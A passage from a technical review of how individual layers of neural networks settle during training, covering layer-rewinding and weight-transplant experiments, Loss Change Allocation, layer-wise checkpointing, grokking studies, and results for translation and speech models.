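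Each row of Zhang and colleagues' grid shows the test error after resetting one layer to each saved checkpoint. A layer's settling checkpoint is the earliest one for which resetting the layer to it, or to any later checkpoint, raises test error by less than a chosen limit. Every layer has one, because resetting to the last checkpoint changes nothing.

In this invented example, the finished network has an error of 8% and the limit is an increase of 2 points, so the error must stay below 10%. The table gives the error (%) after rewinding one layer.

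| Layer | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 20 | Checkpoint 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Layer A settles at checkpoint 20. Resetting layer B to its initial weights is harmless, but resetting it to its weights from checkpoint 1 raises the error by 7 points, so B settles only at checkpoint 5. A reset to checkpoint 0 alone would show that B is ambient but miss the higher error at checkpoint 1.

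The answer depends on the limit. With a limit of 5 points, both layers settle at checkpoint 5. With a limit of half a point, layer B settles at checkpoint 20 and layer A at checkpoint 100. The answer also depends on which checkpoints the experimenter saved. Layer A might have become good enough at any time after epoch 5 and up to epoch 20.

### Layers that were worse after one epoch than before training

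Layer B behaves like many layers in the ResNet50 mentioned earlier, where resetting a layer to checkpoint 0 hurt performance less than resetting it to checkpoint 1. Zhang and colleagues saw this anomaly with one of their training recipes on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

Their tentative explanation is that the network overshoots early in training and later corrects this, based on the distances measured on CIFAR-10. The explanation has weaker support on ImageNet, where more recipes produced the anomaly but the link with distance was less clear.

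One reason for the difference could be that an epoch is much longer on ImageNet. With batches of 128 images, checkpoint 1 comes after about 390 training steps on CIFAR-10 and about 10,000 on ImageNet. A layer could overshoot and return within the first ImageNet epoch, before checkpoint 1 is saved. Saving checkpoints more often would test this.

Batch normalization's stored averages are another possible cause. If rewinding the layers also restored their averages from the first epoch, those averages may have been poorly suited to the final network. Recomputing them after each rewind would test this too.

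Whatever the cause, the performance lost by rewinding a layer may not fall steadily from left to right, so an experimenter can't find the settling checkpoint by testing the middle of a row and then searching only one half.

### Why the settling checkpoint isn't the date of learning

Rewinding tests a layer's old weights with the final weights of the other layers. It shows when the layer became compatible with those final weights, not when it first did something useful.

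Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x, where x is 1 or −1, and the right answer is 4x. By checkpoint 5, training has found w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, which gives the right answer. Weight decay then slowly evens out the two weights until both are close to 2, which also gives the right answer. Rewinding only w₁ to checkpoint 5 now gives about 8x, twice the correct output, and rewinding only w₂ gives about 2x. Judged by the loss after these resets, both weights appear to settle long after checkpoint 5, although the network has given the right answer since that checkpoint.

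The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Neyshabur and colleagues found that early pretraining checkpoints lay outside the finished network's low-loss basin and later ones lay inside it. This may also be why some of their valleys narrowed at a transition point. A layer saved before the network entered the basin may fail with the final versions of its neighbouring layers, even if it worked well with their earlier versions.

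The settling checkpoint can also be too early. In the earlier two-weight network, whose output was (w₁ + w₂)x, resetting either weight to zero did not reduce accuracy. Both weights would therefore settle at checkpoint 0, even though the network could not predict anything until at least one had learned.

The learning rate also affects when a layer appears to settle. Zhang and colleagues cut the rate three times, making it 125 times smaller in the last ten epochs than in the first thirty. Layers that settle soon after a cut may do so because their weights have almost stopped changing. If many layers settle together soon after a cut, the schedule is a more likely cause than a sudden advance in all of them.

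The extra row of the grid shows the whole network's error at each checkpoint, which helps in interpreting the rest of the grid. Suppose the whole network had an error of 30% at epoch 5, but rewinding only layer B to epoch 5 gives an error of 9%. Most of the later improvement then didn't require further change in B. B may still have contributed to that improvement, if B and its neighbours continued to learn things that the neighbours alone could have supplied.

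### Putting later weights into an earlier network

The complementary test takes the network as it was at checkpoint t and gives one layer its final weights:

(θ_1^t, …, θ_{d−1}^t, θ_d^T, θ_{d+1}^t, …, θ_D^t).

If performance jumps, the other layers could already use what this layer had not yet learned. At t = 0, the other layers are all random, and this is the retention test described earlier. At a later t, the other layers are more capable.

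Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For a period early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its general ability to predict text improved throughout this period.

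In each finished model, the researchers identified the head that did most to favour the correct name. They then copied its final weights into the same head at the checkpoint where the model did worst, and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the correct name's average score minus the repeated name's average score.

| Model | At the worst checkpoint | With the final head | At the end of training | Share of the improvement recovered |
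|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% |

Copying eight other heads instead, chosen at random after excluding those most likely to help, recovered between −4.7% and 10.7%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the smallest model raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head wasn't just a weaker version of the final one.

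In that model, the share of the head's attention that went to the second mention of the repeated name rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. The transplant also showed that, at step 2,000, the rest of the network could already use the head. Rewinding the head in the finished model could not have shown this.

A test on the finished model alone might also have missed the head's importance. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output in the finished Pythia-1B with an average, accuracy was still 99%, although the gap between the two names' scores fell by half. This resembles the CLIP experiments, where updates that the network could lose without harm were enough to produce most of the gain alone.

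The experiment covers one head per model and mainly one narrow task. The researchers chose each head because they already knew it mattered at the end of training. The checkpoints from a reset grid would be enough to try the same test on every layer of an image classifier.

A transplanted weight change can fail because the receiving network is too early or too late in training, even when the change contains something useful. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) added weight changes learned at one checkpoint to others from the same run, without further training, and measured how much probability the model gave to legal moves. With a change learned after 193 million tokens (pieces of text), that probability was 0.59 at the change's own checkpoint and 0.61 to 0.62 at every later one, but 0.54 and 0.45 at two earlier ones. A change that taught a permuted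 version of the rule transferred much less well. It was learned after 619 million tokens, and the probability was 0.61 at its own checkpoint but between 0.41 and 0.11 at four earlier ones. In other runs, with a permuted-rule change learned after 226 million tokens, the probability fell from 0.62 at the change's own checkpoint to 0.07 at the last.

Researchers have also moved parts of a checkpoint between separately trained networks. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) does this to study grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The magnitude of the transplanted weights had only a weak effect on the delay before generalization.

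### Adding up each layer's effect on the loss

Another way to date learning is to follow the loss during training and divide each change among the layers. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call this Loss Change Allocation. At each step, they multiply the gradient for every weight by the distance the weight moved. For layer l, the total over training is

A_l = Σ_t g_l(θ^t) · (θ_l^{t+1} − θ_l^t),

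where g_l is the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, not just on the current batch. A negative total means that the layer's movements lowered the loss, and a positive total means that they raised it. The totals for all the layers add up to the change in the network's loss.

That is only approximately true of the formula as written, because the gradient changes within a step. In a 20-layer ResNet, the simple sum overestimated the fall in loss by almost 1,200%. The researchers reduced the error to 0.03% by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, giving the middle one four times the weight of each of the others, and shortening the intervals where necessary.

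The change in loss from resetting a layer, derived earlier, is also a sum of gradients times weight changes. But that sum follows a straight line along which only one layer changes, whereas Loss Change Allocation follows the path of training, along which all the layers change together. The total change in loss between two points is the same along every path, but each layer's share of it depends on the path.

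The network with output (w₁ + w₂)x shows the difference. Its loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and training takes both weights from 0 to 1. The table compares three invented training histories.

| How the weights moved | Allocation to w₁ | Allocation to w₂ | Cost of resetting either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rose together | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| w₁ rose to 1, then w₂ rose to 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| w₁ rose to 2, w₂ rose to 1, then w₁ fell back to 1 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

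All three histories end in the same network, so resetting a given weight changes the loss by the same amount in each. The allocations differ because they measure how each movement changed the loss when it happened. In the last history, moving w₂ only raised the loss, but the finished network depends on w₂'s new value because w₁ has since changed to work with it.

#### Layers that learn on the same steps

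Lan and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the 20 largest peaks in learning, which are steps where the layer lowered the loss more than on the step before or after. In a three-layer MNIST network, 12 of the 20 peaks fell on the same steps in all three layers. When they repeated the analysis for each digit separately, an average of 9.4 peaks coincided, compared with 0.4 when they shifted each layer's record at random by up to two steps.

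One possible reason is that some batches represent the training data well, which improves every layer at once. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against the layers of this network having learned one after another. They could still have different settling checkpoints, since a layer can keep changing after its largest contributions.

The checkpoints ordinarily used for resets would be too far apart to show any of this, because the 20-layer ResNet reached 65% test accuracy within its first 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues' networks took about that many steps to reach checkpoint 1 on CIFAR-10.

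#### Layers that move against the gradient

Summed over training, the first and last layers of that ResNet raised the loss, while all the others lowered it. This held across ten runs. The first layer lowered the loss for a few hundred steps and then increasingly raised it, so its total doesn't show that it helped early on.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. Training used momentum, so each update relied on information that was nine steps old on average. When they shortened this delay for the last layer only, the layer began to lower the loss, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the cut in delay. Its neighbours then lowered the loss less, and some began to raise it.

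They also trained the network with one layer frozen at its initial weights. Freezing the last layer lowered both training and test loss. Freezing the first layer didn't change performance, because the other layers, especially the nearest ones, then helped less. In the two main MNIST networks, by contrast, all the layers helped. In another CIFAR-10 network, the last layer did harm, but freezing it raised the final loss.

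#### Where the two methods disagree

Only the first layer was critical in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network, whereas Lan and colleagues found that every layer in their network had lowered the loss. These results are compatible because an upper layer can contribute to learning and still tolerate being reset to its initial weights at the end, as in the first row of the table above. The networks also differed in width. Lan and colleagues' layers had 100, 50 and 10 units, and Zhang and colleagues had found that all the layers matter in narrow networks.

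A positive allocation doesn't mean a reset would be harmless, either. Resetting the ResNet's first layer would undo its useful early changes along with the harmful later ones, and would give the other layers outputs they are no longer adapted to. Applying both methods to the same network would show how often they disagree, but neither study did this.

Loss Change Allocation is better than resets for finding when a layer's changes lowered the loss, but resets are better for finding what the finished network needs. Both can miss learning that affects only a few examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides changes in loss among directions in weight space, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways. It found sudden improvements on particular kinds of text that were not visible in the smooth overall loss.

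*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) approximates the change in loss at each step as the length of the update times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. Distance reflects only the length of the updates, so it can't show whether they lowered the loss.

### Networks assembled from layers of different ages

Engineers also combine layers from different checkpoints to recover from crashes, which are common when training large language models. Saving the whole model takes time and storage, so some recent systems save only some of the layers at each checkpoint. After a crash, they load the latest saved copy of each layer and continue training.

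In *LLMTailor*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the odd layers of one checkpoint with the even layers of the next, saved 50 or 100 steps later. After further training, two models with seven and eight billion parameters had the same final loss as models whose training had not been interrupted. When the researchers saved some of the layers only a fifth as often, the smaller model ended with a loss of 1.62 instead of 1.60 on held-out text and did worse on four of five benchmarks, while the larger one did better on four of five.

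LayerCheck, a later system from the same group, chooses which layers to save by how much they have changed. As Sun, Huang and colleagues describe in *LayerCheck* (2026), it computes a relative change for each layer at every step,

u_l(t) = mean |W_l(t) − W_l(t−1)| / mean |W_l(t−1)|,

and adds these up. When the accumulated drift reaches a threshold, normally 0.001 and adjusted for the learning rate, the system saves the layer and starts again from zero. It also saves any layer whose last copy is 1,000 steps old.

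The researchers interrupted the fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model three times and restarted it from a mix of layers saved at different checkpoints. The final loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 0.54%. In tests on three models and two datasets, benchmark scores after a single restart were within about one point of those from uninterrupted runs.

This is good evidence that training tolerates small differences in age between layers, but weak evidence about resets to early checkpoints, because the old layers were almost identical to the new ones. Accumulated drift adds up every change to a layer's weights, including changes that later cancel out, so the layer's net change can't be much larger. At the default threshold, a typical layer in the assembled network was therefore within about 0.1% of its latest weights. By comparison, the convolutional layers in the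 vision study described earlier changed by 29% to 119% during training.

The drift rule is compatible with the finding that distance is a poor guide to which layers matter. LayerCheck relies only on the well-supported observation that replacing a layer with a nearly identical copy rarely does much harm. It doesn't have to rank the layers that moved far, because it saves all of them. Sun and colleagues varied the threshold but did not compare drift with other ways of choosing layers, such as measuring how much performance drops when each layer is rewound.

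*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested a more drastic method that restores no old weights. The method replaces a lost group of consecutive layers with a weighted average of the groups before and after it, then continues training. In a language model with 500 million parameters, this worked better than copying one neighbour, and much better than starting the lost layers from random weights. The first and last groups were harder to replace because they have only one neighbour and do more specialized work.

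Repairing lost groups made training longer, because the model had to relearn much of what it had lost. The training times that Blagoev and colleagues report imply that a run that lost no groups needed about 10,000 steps to reach the target loss. With the averaging method, a run needed about 14,500 steps when the chance of losing a group in any hour was 5%, and about 22,000 when it was 16%.

In all these systems, further training can repair a mismatch between layers or reteach a layer, so a successful recovery doesn't show that the layers restored from older checkpoints had already settled. To test that, the experimenter would have to measure the assembled network's loss before training resumes. Each recovery would then also test the effect of rewinding many layers at once, in models with billions of parameters.

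## Have abrupt changes during training been traced to particular layers?

Researchers have only partly traced abrupt changes to particular layers. Speeding up one layer's learning can make a change happen earlier, and copying one attention head can make part of a change appear early. None of the studies discussed below shows that a whole change took place in one layer.

Tracing an abrupt change to a layer requires knowing when the network's behaviour changed and finding an intervention on that layer alone that removes, delays or transfers the change. Rewinding the layer to a checkpoint from before the change might remove it, freezing or slowing the layer during training might delay it, and copying the layer's later weights into an earlier checkpoint might transfer it. The same intervention on other layers should have much less effect, and the network should keep its older abilities. Otherwise,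 the intervention may just have damaged the network.

Dahiya and Blondin's transplant of a single attention head came close to this standard, but only for one narrow skill. A jump in a measurement of one layer during an abrupt change is weaker evidence that the layer caused the change, because all the layers train together and several may change at once.

### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Grokking is an abrupt change whose timing is easy to identify. In the standard setup, a network learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 59, for example, 50 + 20 is 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the experimenter might train the network on half of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training example right, but its test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly, even though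 the training procedure hasn't changed.

Researchers also know roughly what the final solution looks like. The network represents numbers using values that rise and fall periodically at a few frequencies. These frequencies vary with the random seed, so they can be used to identify the solution that a particular run has found.

### Does the embedding layer cause the delay?

An embedding layer is a table that gives each number its own trainable vector. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks of two fully connected layers on arithmetic modulo 97, with and without an embedding layer. Without an embedding layer, the network received the numbers as plain integers. Its training and test accuracy rose together on addition, but it failed to generalize on multiplication. With an embedding layer, the network fitted the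 training data on both tasks and generalized only after a delay.

The networks being compared differ in more than their number of layers. A network that receives plain integers has the size of each number, which makes modular addition easy because the answer is always a + b or a + b − 97. For multiplication, it might have to subtract 97 as many as 95 times. An embedding hides the sizes, and the two tasks then become almost the same problem, since multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 has the same structure as adding modulo 96. The delay on addition could therefore come from losing the size information rather than from the way an embedding layer trains.

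AlquBoj and colleagues propose two causes that do concern training. The first is uneven updates. A number's vector receives a gradient only when that number appears in the batch, whereas weight decay shrinks the vector at every step. On average, one step changes the vector e_i by

−η (λe_i + p_i g_i),

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, p_i the chance that number i appears in the batch, and g_i the gradient. For a rare number, the shrinking can outweigh the learning.

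They tested this by changing which sums went into the training set. Networks generally generalized sooner when every number appeared equally often than when the sums were chosen at random, although the advantage faded with large batches. But a random selection of about 2,800 sums is already fairly even, with each number appearing about 58 times, give or take 6, so uneven updates may not explain the whole difference. Test accuracy was lower with a deliberately skewed selection, but that selection also gave the network fewer examples of some numbers.

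The second proposed cause is coupling between the embedding matrix E and the first layer's weights W. The network multiplies the two, so the gradient for each depends on the other, and if either is poorly adjusted, the other learns slowly. To compensate, AlquBoj and colleagues made the embedding's learning rate ten times that of the other layers, and the networks grokked much sooner on all four tasks they tried. Uneven updates can't account for much of this speed-up, because each batch contained 512 sums and would almost never have left out a number.

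This experiment is the paper's best evidence because changing one layer's training moved the transition. The paper doesn't report giving another layer the same boost, or how many seeds it used, so the result doesn't show that the embedding is special. Other researchers had sped up grokking by copying the embedding of a smaller network that had already generalized. AlquBoj and colleagues mention preliminary trials in which copying other layers seemed to help similarly.

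Their measurements during training also point to different layers. Test accuracy improved as the loss became less sharply curved with respect to the embedding. But in the layer above, the rank of W (roughly the number of independent patterns it responds to) fell at the time of grokking, while the embedding's rank stayed about the same.

### Exchanging norms and directions between runs

*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, published in July 2026, tests which properties of a network's weights carry over to another run. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and writes it as

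θ = r u,

where r is the vector's length, or norm, and u is its direction. The experiment takes two networks, A and B, that started from different seeds and haven't yet grokked. It joins the norm of one to the direction of the other and continues training this "chimera".

The networks were one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59. For each task, the study split 20 seeds into ten pairs. It identified each final solution by the strength of every frequency in the embedding, and scored a chimera by its similarity to B's final solution minus its similarity to A's. Solutions from different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.2, so a chimera would score about 0.8 if it exactly reproduced B's solution and about −0.8 if it exactly reproduced A's.

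| Chimera | Average score, addition | Average score, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| A's direction, average of both norms | −0.707 | −0.736 |
| B's direction, A's norm | 0.478 | 0.725 |
| Random direction, A's norm | −0.031 | −0.051 |

Combining 20 pairs both ways produced 40 chimeras, and in all of them the solution followed the parent that supplied the direction. Changing the norm made almost no difference. Random directions at the same angle to A's direction as B's led to solutions that resembled neither parent. B's direction must therefore have contained something specific to B's eventual solution, even though B had not yet grokked.

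When the study gradually turned the weights from A's direction to B's while keeping A's norm, the final solution switched abruptly from A-like to B-like. In all 20 pairs, the switch came 24% to 44% of the way through the turn if A had a large norm and was still far from grokking, and 64% to 89% of the way through if A had a small norm and was close to grokking. The published probabilities imply that the smaller of these two groups contained only two pairs for addition and three for multiplication. Because the study selected pairs with large differences in norm, it can't show how the switching point varies at norms in between.

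#### The delay and the layers

The norm had a weak effect on when the chimera grokked. Pooled over both tasks, the delay moved about 30% of the way from the direction donor's delay to the norm donor's. For example, if the direction donor grokked after 2,000 steps and the norm donor after 4,000, the chimera would grok after about 2,600. The delay shifted toward the norm donor's in 19 of the 20 pairs.

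The effect on the delay vanished when the study exchanged the norm of only one group of layers, such as attention, whichever group it was. The study gives no figures, so the effects may have been zero or too small to detect. A 30% shift split equally among four groups would be about 8% each.

Directions gave a different result, though the study tested single groups in only three pairs per task. On addition, taking one network's direction for the attention, fully connected or output layers alone gave a score of about 0.6 in that network's favour, but taking all three together gave only 0.145. On multiplication, the separate scores were 0.29 to 0.45 and were again not additive. Several groups could apparently steer the final solution on their own, much as either of two redundant updates could support a task in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. The method couldn't test the embedding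 fairly because the score is computed from it.

#### Do the two studies conflict?

The embedding and chimera studies are compatible. AlquBoj and colleagues try to explain why there is a delay at all, while the norm exchange tests why one run's delay is longer than another's. An embedding layer could slow every run by the same amount and so explain none of the difference between them.

The networks in the chimera study processed the whole training set at every step, so every number's vector received a gradient each time, and the networks still grokked. Uneven updates therefore can't be necessary for grokking, though they might lengthen the delay in other networks.

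Coupling is harder to judge. Exchanging the norm of a whole network multiplies every layer by the same factor, so the embedding keeps its size relative to the layer above. Exchanging only the embedding's norm changes that ratio. If the ratio strongly affects the delay, this exchange should have had an effect, but the study reports none. Without figures for how much the norms changed, we can't tell how serious the disagreement is. The networks also differed in architecture, and weight decay was 1.0 in the chimeras and 0.001 in the simple networks. Raising the learning rate of each layer in turn in the same transformer could test both accounts.

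### Measuring every layer during grokking

Other studies follow the layers through the transition without exchanging or rewinding them. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced an attention head's output on one arithmetic problem with its output on another in a 48-layer transformer, and measured how far the network's answer shifted. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorized the training data, the influential heads were scattered through all the layers. After 100,000 steps, when it had generalized, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers.

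Skipping the attention heads of a layer in either of these regions then ruined accuracy, while skipping those in the middle layers had little effect. Like resetting layers to their initial weights, this test shows which layers the trained network needs, but it doesn't show which layers made the network generalize.

#### Spectra and the overall norm

The weight norm of a whole network can be a poor guide to its stage of training. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps, or two million passes through the data. They used no weight decay and started from weights eight times their usual size. Test accuracy began to rise sharply after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about one million, and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. The norm rose throughout, so it couldn't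 be used to distinguish the improvement from the later collapse.

Prakash and Martin argue that each layer's spectrum does distinguish the stages. They measured the exponent α introduced earlier, whose ideal value in the theory is 2. They also counted "correlation traps" by shuffling the weights within a matrix, which destroys any pattern among them, and looking for singular values much larger than a random matrix should have. A few enormous weights can produce such values, because shuffling moves the weights without shrinking them. The table gives averages over several runs. The trap counts come from their follow-up paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026).

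| Measure | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2025 paper suggests that the collapse might start in the second layer, but its averages show α falling further in the first. The trap counts are also uncertain, because the 2025 table lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, whereas the 2026 table lists none. Traps evidently don't always ruin generalization, since the network trained with weight decay still developed two in the first layer and one in the second, but its test accuracy fell only slightly.

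In 2026, Prakash and Martin repeated the measurements on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Average test accuracy was 97% during the successful stage and 68% after the collapse. Chance on this task is below 1%, so the collapse was not the return to chance that the paper's abstract describes. Each of the eight weight matrices had between three and seven traps, so the traps didn't identify a particular layer. The average α rose from 2.0 to 3.9 during this collapse, whereas it fell in the MNIST network, and 3.9 is well within the theory's range for good layers.

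Martin wrote WeightWatcher, the software that produced these measurements, and helped develop the theory behind them, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the results would be valuable. In the MNIST network, the first layer's strongest pattern came to resemble a digit during the collapse. Rewinding that layer to its weights at one million steps would be even more informative than a replication, because it would show whether the layer's later changes caused the fall in test accuracy.

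The modular addition network also gives some independent support to the chimera study. When test accuracy was 13%, the six strongest frequencies in the embedding were already the six that dominated after grokking. They made up 28% of the embedding's total strength then, 89% after grokking and 12% after the collapse. In that run, the dominant frequencies emerged before most of the improvement in test accuracy, as one would expect if a network's direction before grokking largely determines its solution.

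### The refined local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted it to one component at a time. With all the other weights fixed, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the component's weights that change the loss by less than ε. The refined coefficient is

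λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches zero.

Suppose a component has a single weight w, whose best value is zero. If the loss rises as w², halving ε divides the range of good values by √2, and the coefficient λ is ½. If the loss rises as w⁴, it is flatter near zero and λ is ¼. If w has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. A loss of 100w² also gives ½, so λ doesn't reflect this difference in steepness, which strongly affects how much a reset raises the loss. λ depends on how many directions affect the loss and how flat the loss is along them. Researchers often treat it as a measure of the component's complexity.

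Wang and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near the current ones and averaging the rise in loss. This method assumes that the current weights are at a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers don't guarantee the values for transformers, but they are more confident in how the estimates rank the heads.

Researchers tracked the 16 attention heads of a small two-layer language model. The heads' coefficient curves were similar at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions at the end of training. Heads that had memorized many common word sequences had higher coefficients than heads that followed simple rules, such as closing brackets.

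Two of the heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Their coefficients were nearly equal at the end of training, but the curves measured on computer code showed that one head had developed several thousand steps before the other. Wang and colleagues checked this with an intervention. They replaced each head's output with its average and measured how well the model used earlier text, and the timing agreed with the curves.

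They also found that a function can move between layers. At step 8,500, a head in the first layer helped the model to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a head in the second layer had taken over this role, which it had shown no sign of playing earlier. Rewinding either head in the finished model could therefore easily mislead researchers about where the model first learned the phrase.

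#### Matching the curves to events

Researchers have mostly matched these curves to known events after the fact. Wang and colleagues classified the heads by what they did at the end of training, and took the training stages from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That study computed the coefficient for the whole model, placed stage boundaries wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with each stage.

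The study found such changes in four of the language model's five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned longer common sequences, and then formed the heads needed for induction. The researchers found nothing significant in the fifth stage, and they leave the question of a causal link to future work. Some matches between changes and stages would be likely even if the stage boundaries were arbitrary, given enough measures to choose from.

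In two cases, however, Wang and colleagues measured the curves first and then tested what they suggested, which is better evidence than a match found afterwards. They used the curves to predict that one induction head specialized in patterns common in code, and the examples on which the model's performance dropped most without that head supported this. They also used the curves to find a group of heads that had begun to work together across the two layers, and confirmed this by intervening on the heads' outputs.

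Even when a change in behaviour can be dated precisely, much of the learning behind it may have happened earlier. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later performed induction began passing information to one another during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it.

### Rewinding a layer across the transition

None of the studies discussed here rewinds a single layer of a grokked network to a checkpoint from before the transition. The experiment would take little compute because the networks are small. It would also have an advantage over resets in image classifiers, because the network already fits its training data perfectly before the transition. If rewinding a layer lowered test accuracy to chance but left training accuracy at 100%, the layer's later changes would be necessary for generalization but not for fitting the training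 data. If both accuracies fell, the cause could be a mismatch between the rewound layer and the others.

Weight decay complicates the comparison because it can shrink the whole network as grokking approaches. The weights of a layer from an earlier checkpoint may then be too large relative to those of neighbouring layers. The experimenter could test the old layer both at its original scale and rescaled to its final norm. The reverse test described earlier, putting one layer's final weights into an earlier network, would be just as easy to run.

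The choice of final checkpoint matters too. In the chimera study's networks, the mix of frequencies kept changing after test accuracy had risen, and 90% of this change typically took another 1,250 to 1,850 steps. Even a layer saved as soon as the network generalized might therefore work poorly with the final weights of the other layers.

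## Do the findings hold for transformers, speech models and fine-tuning?

The basic finding, that some layers tolerate a reset and others don't, holds well beyond image classifiers. The position of the critical layers varies between models. They were toward both ends of a translation model, and more often toward the top of a speech recognizer. In one language model that had learned new languages, resetting certain layers ruined translation but hardly affected reading comprehension.

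### Translation models

A translation transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, tested a model with six layers in each. Every layer contains self-attention and a feed-forward block (fully connected layers), and each decoder layer also has attention that draws on the encoder's output, for a total of 30 components.

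Wang and Tu scored each component with a simpler version of module criticality that leaves out noise and distance. A component's score was the smallest share α of its displacement that it could keep while the model lost less than 0.5 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They also masked each component by replacing its output with zeros.

By both measures, the decoder's feed-forward blocks mattered most and its self-attention least. Components in the lower encoder and upper decoder mattered more than those in between. The measures gave different results for the lowest feed-forward blocks in the decoder. Masking these blocks greatly damaged the translations, but their criticality was low because the translations recovered once the weights had moved a small part of the way from their initial to their trained values. A full reset would therefore overstate how critical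 these blocks are.

The pattern held with two other seeds, a deeper model and a wider one, but Wang and Tu used masking for those checks, so the checks don't directly confirm the reset results. They also found through masking that more components became important as the training data grew, and fewer with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

In their last experiment, Wang and Tu reset seven unimportant components, all in the decoder, and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. BLEU rose from 27.56 to 27.70 for English to German and from 40.75 to 41.03 for English to French. The same extra training without the reset gave 27.53 and 40.63. The gains are smaller than the 0.5-point drop they treat as significant.

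### Speech recognition

Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, reset the encoder layers of Conformers, which are transformers with added convolutions. Their three models had 10, 31 and 119 million parameters and were trained on about 960 hours of transcribed speech. Re-initialization usually did slightly less harm than re-randomization, but the pattern across layers was similar. The same was true of residual blocks in image classifiers, which have shortcuts around them, as does every part of a Conformer layer.

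Larger models had more ambient layers. In all five training runs of the largest model, several layers could be reset to new random weights with almost no rise in word error rate. The models had nearly the same number of layers (16, 16 and 17) but very different layer sizes, so this resembles the effect of width in the MNIST networks more than the effect of depth in the ResNets.

When the researchers re-randomized layers at several points during training, the ambient layers were at first spread throughout the model and separated clearly from the critical ones only late in training. In these tests, the other layers had their weights from that point in training, whereas rewinding a layer of the finished network leaves the others with their final weights.

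Batch normalization again made the layers less robust to resetting. Group normalization left more of them ambient. It rescales a layer's outputs using only the current example and needs no stored averages, so this result fits the suspicion that faulty rescaling causes part of the damage in networks with batch normalization.

Zhou and colleagues also compared how far the weights had moved during training. In the largest model, the attention weights moved farther in the higher layers, which were also more likely to be critical. Neither the convolutions nor the smallest model's attention weights showed this pattern, so distance helped identify critical layers only for some weights in some models. Because the researchers reset whole layers, they couldn't tell whether resetting the attention weights caused the damage.

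They then used the resets in federated learning, where users' devices do part of the training. To save memory, each device trained a model with some parameters left out. With about 10% of the parameters missing, the word error rate was 6.5% when they were left out of three ambient layers and 7.3% when they were left out of four critical ones. Spreading the missing parameters evenly over all layers gave 6.6%, so most of the benefit came from sparing the critical layers.

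### Robot control

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* tested agents that used camera images to steer two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, toward a target. Some agents trained with colours and textures that changed randomly at every step, and some also received the arm's joint positions. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer (which carries information from one moment to the next) and an output layer.

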